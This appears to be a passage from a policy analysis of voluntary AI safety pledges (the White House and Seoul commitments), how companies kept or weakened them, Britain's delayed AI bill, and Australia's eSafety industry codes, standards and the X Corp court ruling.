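The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. Companies promised to test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They promised to protect unreleased model weights from thieves and insiders, and to reward outsiders who reported faults. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, and study risks to society such as bias. Most of the companies presumably already wanted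 to fulfil the eighth commitment, which was to build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

Much of the wording was loose. Companies promised to "work toward" sharing information and to commit "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than anything already released, including GPT-4, so a company whose models never surpassed GPT-4 had very few obligations under it. The September group signed a version that compared new models with each company's own best model instead.

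The White House pledges took effect immediately and were to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. The text set no penalty for a breach and assigned nobody to check for breaches. Fortune (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The White House described the pledges as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, so the companies had some reason to expect a law.

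### Scores against the White House list

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their original wording. They looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two team members independently scored all 480 pairings of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

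The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better.

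Results varied just as much between commitments. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising. The commitment on labelling AI-generated content had the highest average, 92%, but half the companies met it only because they made no audio or image models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government, through agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

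Protection of model weights came out worst. Eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The body of the paper gives 22.9%, but that figure is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and the best three got two-thirds.)

A zero in this study means the team found no adequate public evidence. Companies had promised to publish reports about their models, but not proof that they were keeping the other commitments. The scoring was also generous in places, because a company got credit for a constructive step even if it did something contradictory elsewhere. The team could not tell how much of this conduct the pledge had caused. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they changed because of it, which would have been easy to ask for in 2023.

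### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was more specific. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists 16 signatories, including Zhipu from China, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, and most of the leading American developers.

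Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Under the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company had to name thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could bring the risk back under the threshold.

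However, each company set its own thresholds and judged whether its models had crossed them. It could keep information private if publishing would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, though it was supposed to share more with its home government. It could also change its approach if it published the change and the reasons. Like the White House list, the text set no consequences for a breach.

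The UK government followed up with a conference in San Francisco in November 2024 for developers to discuss their draft frameworks. Four more organisations also signed the Seoul commitments, bringing the total to 20.

Twelve of those 20 had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. At least two of the twelve frameworks, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, existed before Seoul, so the pledge could have prompted ten at most. That is still a fair result for an unenforceable promise, and the deadline probably helped.

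The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, graded the companies' frameworks soon after the deadline. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and deceptive models, but found that the industry as a whole had not done what it promised, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve documents against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% for stating how much risk it would accept in terms that an outsider could check. Nine scored zero for looking for risks that nobody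 had yet identified, and seven for involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most could have promised far more without inventing anything new. Some of those best practices came from companies well behind the frontier, such as G42, which made the strongest commitment to outside audits. Such a promise may be easy to make when a company's models are nowhere near a dangerous threshold, so a strong document isn't necessarily a sign of a careful developer.

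### Two years after Seoul

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, gathered evidence up to June 2026 under 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded it on a scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3). The table shows these grades beside the companies' record on the two pledges.

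| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Seoul framework, mid-2026 | AI Safety Index, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | Published | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | Published | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not a signatory | Signed, none published | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not a signatory | Not a signatory | 0.87 |
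| xAI | Not a signatory | Published | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | Not a signatory | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | Signed, none published | 0.33 |

Z.ai and Mistral, which signed at Seoul and then published no framework, scored no better on the index than Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which never signed. Nine companies are too few to prove anything, but companies earn some credit for signing, so if anything the index should favour the signatories. They also earn credit for answering the institute's survey, which Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not do.

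The index lists the published frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still being put into practice, more than a year after the deadline. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work on it. Under the Seoul text, companies were meant to assess risks before deployment, and a regulator would normally settle whether internal use counts as deployment.

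### Frameworks that became weaker

A company can rewrite its promises at any time if no law requires it to keep them, as xAI did between February and August 2025. Stelling and colleagues compared the two versions and found that the first committed xAI to having outsiders test its safeguards, while the second said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also replaced a promise to immediately notify law enforcement with a statement that it may notify them. Google DeepMind also weakened parts of its framework in 2025, although the new version covered more risks, including manipulation and misaligned models.

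Neither company gave a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may simplify its public document while improving its internal practices. But the Seoul text required companies to publish their reasons for changing their approach, so both companies seem to have broken that part of the commitment, even if their internal practices improved.

Anthropic handled its retreat differently. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. Stelling and colleagues note in a revision of their paper that the company published extensive reasoning for this change, so it met the duty to explain itself. The change is harder to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model at all when safeguards fall short, because that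 promise made no exception for what competitors were doing.

The Future of Life Institute found that four companies had weakened their safety commitments. Anthropic now takes its competitors' actions into account when considering a pause. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if rivals behave differently. Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled earlier pause commitments, and Meta has also backed away from its own. One of the institute's reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

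There is a reasonable argument for such conditions. If a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. Such conditions are also close to the strategy that did best in the racing model of Han and colleagues, where teams took precautions only against a rival that had also committed. But teams in the model could be slowed down if they broke their word, which gave each some assurance about the other. The Seoul signatories had no such assurance, and although they had all made the same promise, several wrote their frameworks as if the others might not keep it.

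Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each wants well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. None offered to go first. An outside enforcer would be useful under these conditions, and the companies are in effect asking for one.

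### Missing evidence and missing conduct

Whether a low score shows that a company broke its promise depends on what the company had promised, though critics often treat the score as proof. Mistral and Zhipu promised to publish a framework and neither has, so outsiders can tell that they missed the deadline without seeing inside either company. Outsiders can also tell when a company changes its framework without explanation.

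Promises about internal conduct are much harder to judge. A company may guard its model weights well but not disclose how, because the details would help a thief. Eleven companies scored zero for weight security, but this is weak evidence of neglect. Still, Wang and colleagues observe that at least one company met each indicator, so some disclosure must be possible. Half of the 16 companies also scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report faults. Companies have good reason to advertise these rewards, since people can't claim a reward they haven't heard of, so silence probably means that a company was not offering them or was doing it badly.

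The Future of Life Institute admits that it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. A public authority could solve both problems if it had the power to demand documents, interview staff and punish false answers, whereas more indicators or reviewers would not. Even if it never imposed a standard, such a regulator would let everyone else learn more about these promises and would raise the chance of detection (q in the last section).

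### The case for voluntary pledges

The pledges did have advantages, including speed and international reach. The Seoul commitments came six months after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and covered companies from the United States, China, France, South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. No single legislature could have bound all of these companies.

The pledges also gave outsiders a common standard for judging companies. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the Seoul commitments to speed up the development of shared standards and to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The British government published his comment with its announcement, along with some twenty other endorsements. He was right about the second effect. Stelling and colleagues were able to score twelve frameworks because companies had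 published them, and Wang and colleagues needed the White House text to write their indicators.

One paragraph of the Seoul text repeats all eight White House commitments, mostly in the same words. The idea of a published safety framework later entered law through the European Union's code of practice and a Californian statute. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, had predicted at Seoul that the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed them but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

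The opposite worry is that early self-regulation can weaken the push for a law, as Fleckinger and Glachant showed in a model. The American and European experience does not settle whether this happens, because legislators in both places went on to write rules. Britain is a better test because its government had both a pledge and a promise to legislate.

### Britain's postponed bill

Britain asked developers for access to their models before it promised any law. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let government testers examine new models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given the British AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would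 push for mandatory ones. The ministry replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". This is one small example of how a government can cite voluntary pledges in response to calls for a law.

The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. Labour won, but no bill followed. In January 2026 a speaker in the House of Lords complained that the government had "stalled" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker said ministers were supposed to introduce the legislation in that session of Parliament, which was nearly over. Companies had to prepare for rules that might be heavy-handed without knowing what they would be.

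By September 2026 Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, but still no bill. That month the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* says that Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report in Parliament. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also be a source of solutions. He had given the minister for AI safety a seat at the Cabinet table, but neither he nor the minister had the legal power to require access to the model.

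A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in the same month. Burnham already wanted to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to broker a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Burnham set out the plan on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the House of Commons committees. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that he had indicated such principles should come before a British bill.

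The model in the last section partly supports Burnham's order of events, because Britain is a much smaller market than the United States or the European Union, so a developer would lose less revenue by leaving it. Rules that the G20 countries adopted together would be far harder to escape. But the compact, as he describes it, is an agreement on principles between governments, and each government would still have to pass a law before it could compel a company to do anything. Burnham also says that AI capable of improving itself "has come a lot closer in recent months", which makes further delay riskier. Britain could draft its own bill while the negotiations continue.

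There is little sign that the promised bill changed what any developer did. Google DeepMind is the best test because its head office is in London, so it would find British law hardest to avoid. It loosened its framework in 2025, while the manifesto promise was still outstanding, and xAI and Anthropic made their changes in the same period. All three might have retreated further without the prospect of British legislation, and companies may have made unseen preparations. The Future of Life Institute reports that five companies, including these three, published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines under American and European laws approached. Those laws gave the companies a date and a text to prepare for, although the timing does not prove that the laws caused the changes.

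The form of the promise may explain part of this. A backstop gives companies a way to avoid the harsher rule, and Labour offered none. It said it would legislate, but not that it would hold off if the companies kept their Seoul commitments. The chance of a law was therefore the same whether or not a company cooperated. In the notation of the last section, p − r was zero, so a company would spend nothing to prevent the law. A developer had a reason to lobby over the bill's contents if it believed the promise, and could ignore the promise otherwise.

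## Australia's first online safety codes and the standards imposed in place of two

Australian law contains the conditional threat that Labour's promise in Britain lacked. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations write safety codes for their own part of the internet. If a code is too weak, the eSafety Commissioner, whose office calls itself eSafety, can write binding rules in its place. Julie Inman Grant, the commissioner at the time, rejected two of the first eight codes in 2023 and replaced them with her own rules, which cover email, messaging, file storage and some generative AI services.

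### How the Act makes codes and standards

Part 9, Division 7 of the Act divides the online industry into eight sections: social media, messaging services, apps and websites, search engines, app stores, hosting services, internet service providers, and businesses that make, supply, install or maintain connected equipment (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021). Messaging services, which the Act calls "relevant electronic services", include email, text messages and online games. Apps and websites, which it calls "designated internet services", are a catch-all category that includes online storage for files and photos.

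The Commissioner begins by asking an association that represents a section of the online industry to write a code on specified matters, and must allow at least 120 days. The association must publish its draft, give the public and the section's companies at least 30 days to comment, and consider their comments. The Commissioner may register the code if she is satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards" on every matter of substantial relevance to the community. A registered code applies to every company in the section, whether or not it belongs to the association.

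Under section 145, the Commissioner can write an industry standard instead if the association produces no code, misses interim targets set in her request, or submits a draft without appropriate safeguards. She can also do so if a section of the industry has no association and none appears after she publishes a notice. Once a registered code is 180 days old, she can tell the association that wrote it that the code is deficient, and impose a standard if the association doesn't fix it in the time she allows.

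Before making a standard, the Commissioner must be satisfied that the standard is necessary or convenient, publish a draft, take comments for at least 30 days and have due regard to them. The minister can give her written directions about using the power, and Parliament can disallow a standard within a short period. In *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner*, Federal Court judge Raper (2026) took these limits to show that Parliament wanted codes to come first and standards to be the exception.

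A company that breaches a code can be fined only if it disobeys a direction from the Commissioner to comply, whereas a company that breaches a standard can be fined straight away. In 2023 the maximum fine was A$687,500 a day for each offence, according to iTnews' *eSafety rejects two sectors' commitments to reduce illegal and harmful content*.

The Act gives the Commissioner most of an enforcement pyramid, including the middle levels that some agencies lack. She can issue a formal warning or an infringement notice, accept a promise enforceable in court, or ask a court for an injunction or a civil penalty. At the peak, the Federal Court can order a service to shut down in Australia if it has broken this part of the Act at least twice in a year and therefore poses a significant risk to the community.

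### The first round of codes

The first codes covered "class 1" material, which is anything that Australia's classification scheme has refused to classify or would refuse. eSafety's *Background to the Phase 1 industry codes* names six associations, including the Digital Industry Group (DIGI) and the Communications Alliance, that formed a steering group to write all eight codes. eSafety had outlined what it wanted in a position paper it gave them in September 2021, before the Act came into force.

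Inman Grant sent the formal requests on 11 April 2022, with a deadline of 9 September, which she later moved to 18 November. The associations submitted all eight drafts that day. On 9 February 2023 she told them that none of the drafts was likely to pass.

The draft code for messaging services required only very large, high-risk services to look for known images of child abuse. In eSafety's letter on the draft, *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023), Inman Grant said the duty should also cover smaller high-risk services, and encrypted ones so far as their technology allowed. She also objected that the promise to keep investing in safety covered only what a company needed to comply with the code, and so did nothing to improve detection of new abuse material.

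Inman Grant noted that the draft fell short of voluntary principles on child abuse that Apple, Google, Match Group, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed since 2020. So companies had jointly proposed a binding code weaker than promises some of them had already made individually. This may be because companies risk little by making a promise nobody can enforce, or because an association has to satisfy its most reluctant members, as in Manzini's bargaining model.

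Each letter also contained a threat that if Inman Grant refused to register a code, she intended to "determine an industry standard" for that section. In *Statement of Preliminary Views*, Inman Grant (2023) repeated this wording to the associations responsible for apps and websites.

The associations sent back revised drafts on 31 March. On 31 May Inman Grant accepted five of them, for social media, app stores, hosting, internet service providers and equipment. She registered those on 16 June, and they took effect six months later. She rejected the codes for messaging services and for apps and websites, and put off a decision on the code for search engines.

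Five codes had gone from failing to passing in 50 days, the best evidence in this episode that the threat worked. In eSafety's announcement, Inman Grant thanked the industry for "significant amendments" since February. But the February letters also explained in detail what each draft lacked, so some drafts may have improved because the industry now knew what would satisfy her. The effects of the threat and the advice cannot be separated.

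The minister for communications, Michelle Rowland, could have opposed Inman Grant's decision but did not. The Australian Government noted the decision and thanked the industry for its efforts. This support was mild, but it meant the companies could not expect a minister to intervene for them. Parker found that firms sometimes expect such help when a regulator takes a hard line.

### Thirty-two months

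eSafety published draft standards for the two rejected sections on 20 November 2023. eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) records that it emailed 201 interested people and organisations, received 51 written submissions, and held one meeting for industry and another for civil society groups and academics. It registered the final standards on 21 June 2024, and they came into force on 22 December 2024.

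| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Associations write the first drafts | 11 April to 18 November 2022 | 221 |
| eSafety comments, associations redraft, eSafety decides | 18 November 2022 to 31 May 2023 | 194 |
| eSafety drafts the standards | 31 May to 20 November 2023 | 173 |
| eSafety consults and finishes the text | 20 November 2023 to 21 June 2024 | 214 |
| Companies prepare to comply | 21 June to 22 December 2024 | 184 |

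The total is 986 days, or a little over 32 months. The Act requires only about five months of this (120 days for the request and 30 days of consultation on a standard). The six months that companies had to prepare were set by the standards, not the Act.

The Act required the Commissioner to make reasonable efforts to have a code for each section within six months of the law taking effect on 23 January 2022, or a standard within twelve. Inman Grant sent her requests eleven weeks after that date, when the 120-day minimum already made the six-month target impossible to meet. The standards missed the twelve-month target by nearly 17 months.

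### The search engine code

Generative AI delayed the search engine code. In early 2023, search companies announced that they would build AI chat and summary features into their products, and the March draft did not cover these features. Inman Grant called the draft "not fit for purpose" and gave the associations four weeks to revise it. They sent a new version on 6 July and another, after further comments, on 14 August. In early September, she decided to register it.

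eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for that decision explains how the final text deals with AI. The definitions of "search functionality" and "search results" now cover any feature that uses AI, so every duty in the code applies to an AI answer as well as to a list of links. The Act's definition of class 1 material already included synthetic images, which meant that nobody had to amend the law to reach them.

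Search companies have several duties specific to AI. They must take appropriate steps to ensure that AI summaries and long answers do not return child abuse material, work to reduce the risks from AI-generated material that people can find through their services, and, where relevant, make clear when a user is dealing with an AI feature. Before adding any feature that significantly raises the risk of people finding class 1 material, they must review that risk and take reasonable steps to reduce it.

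The search code was acceptable 100 days after the Commissioner postponed her decision on it, while the standards replacing the other two codes were registered 387 days after she rejected them. The associations negotiating over search had just seen her carry out her threat against the other two codes, so they had good reason to take it seriously. They also had less to object to, because "appropriate steps" is a flexible duty and no search company wants its new AI feature to produce abuse material. The episode is good evidence that a code can keep up with a new technology when the regulator is prepared to withhold registration, but weaker evidence that a threat can make companies accept something they strongly oppose.

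### What the companies lost by refusing

eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for rejecting the code on apps and websites concentrates on online storage, such as Apple's iCloud, Google Drive and Microsoft's OneDrive. Offenders share login details for these accounts and use them to pass on abuse material. The replacement is eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024). The table compares the two texts as they apply to storage services.

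| Matter | Rejected code, March 2023 | Standard, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding known child abuse material | No duty | Must detect and remove it, or take other appropriate action where detection is not feasible |
| Investing in better detection | No duty | A yearly programme for services with at least 500,000 monthly users in Australia |
| Enforcing the service's own terms of use | No duty if the company considered itself unable to review the material | Must enforce them appropriately, and produce evidence of having done so if the matter goes to court |
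| Fine for a breach | Only after disobeying a direction | Immediately available |

The standard for messaging services made a similar change. Inman Grant had complained that the final draft code still exempted email and some partly encrypted messaging services from the duty to detect known abuse material. According to eSafety's *Registration of the Relevant Electronic Services Standard* (2024), the duty now covers communication services, including email, as well as dating services, games that let players share images or links, and any other service rated high-risk.

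The standards were largely what Inman Grant had asked for in February 2023. That was fair, but as Dawson and Segerson's reasoning implies, it weakened her threat because the standard was not noticeably worse for the companies than the code she wanted. The companies in the two rejected sections gained another year without the new duties by waiting. If they had agreed to her terms in March 2023, the duties would presumably have bound them from 16 December 2023, when the other five codes took effect.

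Waiting also had disadvantages. The companies lost control of the drafting and the code's protection from immediate fines, and they risked larger fines in future. In December 2024, eleven days before the standards came into force, the Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024* raised the basic penalty from 500 penalty units to 30,000. The maximum for a company is five times higher, or A$49.5 million at the time, according to the Department of Infrastructure's fact sheet *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*.

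This increase was smaller than it looks because the same Act stopped counting each day of a continuing breach as a separate offence. Under the old rule, a company that ignored a standard for more than 60 days could in theory have owed more than it would now. Parliament also raised the fine for disobeying a direction to follow a code by the same amount, so the increase did not make refusing a code any more expensive than signing one.

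### Scanning and encryption

The associations told eSafety that the reason for leaving storage services out of the detection duty was "privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings". This objection was at least consistent with their accepting the same duty for higher-risk social media, where much of what people post is public.

eSafety replied that companies could find known material without anyone looking through private files. Specialist organisations verify an abuse image and compute a digital fingerprint of it, called a hash. A storage service computes the hash of each file and checks it against the list. More than 200 organisations already used PhotoDNA, a widely used tool of this kind, and some of the main storage services had similar tools. Inman Grant put its false positive rate at one in 50 billion in iTnews' *eSafety lays out industry standards enforcing online message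 and file scans*.

That figure is fairly good evidence against the fear of false accusations for known images. It doesn't cover tools that try to recognise new abuse material, which eSafety admitted had often not been tested or used on a large scale. It also doesn't address objections to the scanning itself. Electronic Frontiers Australia (EFA), a digital rights group, argued that compulsory scanning of private communications would set a dangerous precedent, because a government could later extend it to other kinds of material. The group also worried about whistleblowers who rely on secure messaging, and complained that civil society had too little say in drafting the codes.

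End-to-end encryption made the dispute harder to resolve. Only the sender and the recipient can read an encrypted message, so the company carrying it cannot compare its contents with a list of hashes. During the consultation on the draft standards, eSafety's *Statement on end-to-end encryption and draft industry standards* said that the drafts did not require services to break encryption. It noted that encrypted services could still check profile pictures and the names of group chats, which are not encrypted, and look for suspicious patterns of behaviour.

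The final standards put the assurance into law. A company does not have to use a detection system if doing so would build a systemic weakness into its service, create a new ability to decrypt messages, or make its encryption less effective. It is also exempt where detection is not technically feasible or "reasonably practicable", which allows it to weigh cost and the limits of its business model against the harm. In each case it must take appropriate alternative action, and the Commissioner can demand a report justifying that action.

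The exception met the main objection of encrypted services. It may not have met the objection to scanning in general, since the duty still covers ordinary storage accounts and unencrypted messages. The exception doesn't specifically address software that checks an image on the user's own phone before encrypting it. A company could argue that such software is a systemic weakness, and eSafety could argue that it leaves the encryption intact.

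### Generative AI services and model platforms

The rejected code for apps and websites had no category for generative AI. The standard that replaced it has two, so the delay also gave the regulator time to account for newer technology. In a field that changes this fast, a replacement standard may cover things the original code would have missed, so delay may not benefit companies that resist a code, although they usually assume it will.

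One new category, the "high impact generative AI" service, covers any app or website that lets people produce material with a machine learning model and can produce, roughly, pornography or material that the classification scheme would refuse to classify. A service falls outside the category if its controls make that risk "immaterial". eSafety gave the example of apps that make pornography or "nudify" photographs without effective controls to protect children.

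The exemption gives developers a good reason to build safeguards, because effective ones remove most of the other duties. It also lets the company initially judge whether its own safeguards are good enough. A service outside the category must normally assess its risk before launch, including what its AI features could generate, and the Commissioner can ask to see the assessment.

A service inside the category must:

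- prevent its AI features from producing child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material;
- regularly test its models for the risk that people will use them to make such material, and promptly adjust the models or add safeguards afterwards;
- automatically detect child abuse material in training data, users' prompts and outputs, and act on it;
- make its outputs distinguishable as AI-generated, for instance by embedding a marker of their origin;
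- show warnings to people in Australia who look for abuse images, and direct people to places where they can report such material or get help.

A provider with at least a million monthly users in Australia must also run a yearly programme to develop better safeguards. The Commissioner can require a compliance report with supporting evidence, though not in the first year and no more than once every twelve months after that. A note to the standard allows companies to rely on whatever other measures they have if they build on models they cannot fully inspect or alter.

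The other new category is the "model distribution platform", a site where people can upload machine learning models for others to use. The platform must require anyone who uploads a model to have taken appropriate steps to minimise the risk that it will generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If the platform learns that people are using a model to generate such material, it must take appropriate action, such as limiting access to the model. It must also provide a way to complain about what a model produces, and must tell the Commissioner on request how many models broke its rules.

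A platform does not have to scan or test models itself. Its duties depend mostly on what it finds out, and it may find out very little once someone has downloaded a model and is running it at home. This gap is serious because downloaded models are the hardest to control, but it is difficult to see what duty on the platform would close it.

Developers that supply pre-trained models for other businesses to build into their own products have the lightest duties, because the standard treats these models as "enterprise" services in the lowest risk tier. The developer must keep records, hand over certain documents on request, and notify the Commissioner of new features that significantly increase the risk of high impact material. The customer that offers the model to the public takes on the remaining duties. By contrast, a frontier safety framework leaves testing to the developer.

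Even so, the duties on generative AI services resemble a small safety code. Companies must test for a named danger, fix what the tests reveal, watch for misuse and report to a regulator, which covers much of what Anderljung and colleagues proposed for frontier developers. The standard addresses a narrower set of dangers, however. The definition of pro-terror material includes instructions for carrying out a terrorist act, so a chatbot's plan for a biological attack could fall within it. But the standard regulates material that people generate and share, and does not cover a model that escapes human control or models that a company uses only internally.

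### Who should write the first draft

The industry associations wanted codes to remain the main instrument, and they disliked having two kinds of rules that worked differently. DIGI told eSafety that the draft standards and the codes used different tests to decide which rules applied to a service with several functions. It preferred the codes' test, which depended on the service's main purpose. eSafety adopted that test for apps and websites. It dropped any such test for messaging services, and X Corp later took eSafety to court over the result.

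Child protection groups were less sympathetic to the codes. Bushell-Embling (2023) reported in *eSafety's decision to reject online safety codes welcomed* that International Justice Mission Australia, which campaigns against the exploitation of children, supported the rejections. A group that supports a rejection may still want industry to try again, but it could easily go on to ask why industry should draft the rules at all.

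Lynelle Briggs, who reviewed Australia's earlier online safety laws for the government in 2018, had already concluded that co-regulation as it then stood was not adequately addressing threats of harm. One remedy was to give the Commissioner power to write standards. Parliament granted that power but kept codes as the first option.

The first round gives critics of industry drafting a lot of evidence. Companies had a direct interest in weak rules, all eight of their first drafts fell short, and in two sections eSafety began drafting its own text after more than a year of negotiation. eSafety then took 571 days to draft the two standards, consult on them and bring them into force. If it had begun on 11 April 2022 and worked at the same speed, standards would have been in force by early November 2023, about six weeks before the first five industry codes took effect.

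That calculation is too favourable to the regulator, which would have needed more time to write eight standards than two. It would also have had no industry drafts to work from. The rejected code for apps and websites had already sorted a wide range of services into risk tiers, with separate categories for pornography sites, news and entertainment, business software and online storage. eSafety kept nearly all of that structure, strengthened the duties on storage and added the categories for AI. If regulators are better at judging rules than at drafting them, as Schuett and colleagues assume, even a rejected code is useful to them.

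## How the imposed standards fared in court and in enforcement

An industry code had covered the social network X since December 2023. A year later, eSafety told X's owner, X Corp, to follow the new messaging standard instead, because X users can send each other private messages. X Corp's lawyers replied that the company might sue, according to Information Age's *X wins lawsuit against Australia's eSafety Commissioner*. X Corp sued in May 2025, and the Federal Court ruled for the company in *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* on 12 August 2026.

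### Three categories of service

The case depended on how the Online Safety Act defines three kinds of service. A social media service is one whose "sole or primary purpose" is to let people interact socially, and on which they can post material. The definition of messaging services contains no purpose test. Apps and websites are the catch-all category, which expressly excludes social media and messaging services.

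Both sides agreed that X was a social media service. X Corp belongs to DIGI, one of the associations behind the codes, and had helped create the social media code. Under the introductory terms shared by all the codes, a company would have to follow only one code or standard for each service, whichever best fitted the service's predominant purpose.

eSafety's draft messaging standard of November 2023 contained a similar rule, under which the standard gave way to any code closer to what the service mainly did. The final version of June 2024 instead applied "to the exclusion of any industry code". In an internal email five weeks earlier, eSafety staff had explained that the change would stop "forum shopping" between the messaging standard and the social media code. They expected many services to meet both definitions, and wanted those services to follow only the standard. eSafety did not publish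 the new wording for comment before making it law.

The worry about forum shopping was reasonable. Information Age reported that platforms consider the standard more burdensome than the social media code in some ways, so a social network with private messages had reason to prefer the code. But most large social networks have private messages, so the change would have left few large companies under the code.

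### The arguments and the ruling

Inman Grant argued that nothing in the Act stops a service from belonging to two categories. Parliament had expressly separated apps and websites from social media and messaging, but had not separated social media and messaging from each other. A company in two sections of the industry could take part in consultations for both, and DIGI had submitted draft codes for both. She also argued that the Act had to cope with new technology and that companies should not be able to choose the rules they preferred.

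X Corp argued that each service belongs to only one category. If private messages alone made a social network a messaging service, the two categories would overlap enormously and the separate definition of social media would have little purpose.

Justice Raper agreed with X Corp. In her view, the words "sole or primary purpose" tell a court how to classify a service with several functions. The bill's explanatory memorandum mentioned messaging on Facebook and Instagram, so Parliament knew about the overlap when it passed the Act.

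Raper found support in the rest of the Act. The minister can set separate safety expectations for each category, so a service in two categories could face contradictory expectations. Under the Act, a standard overrides an inconsistent code, but there is no rule for a conflict between two codes or two standards. Raper inferred that Parliament had not expected one service to face such a conflict.

Raper also relied on the Act's preference for codes. Inman Grant had not used the procedure for deficient codes, which would have given the social media section a chance to fix its code. Raper thought applying another section's standard to X would "effectively bypass the consultative industry-led model".

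The argument from the definitions is weaker than Raper suggests, because a test of primary purpose shows which services count as social media but doesn't rule out that they also count as messaging. The argument from co-regulation is more persuasive. The social media section had written a code that Inman Grant accepted, but its members then faced a tougher rule. A threat that persists after companies cooperate (r in the earlier model) makes them less willing to agree to a code. So the ruling reduced the reach of one standard, but it may have given industries more reason to write acceptable codes.

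### What the court left undecided

X Corp had also asked the court to declare the messaging standard invalid if it applied to X. Raper did not decide this, because X Corp had already won and courts prefer not to rule on validity unless they must.

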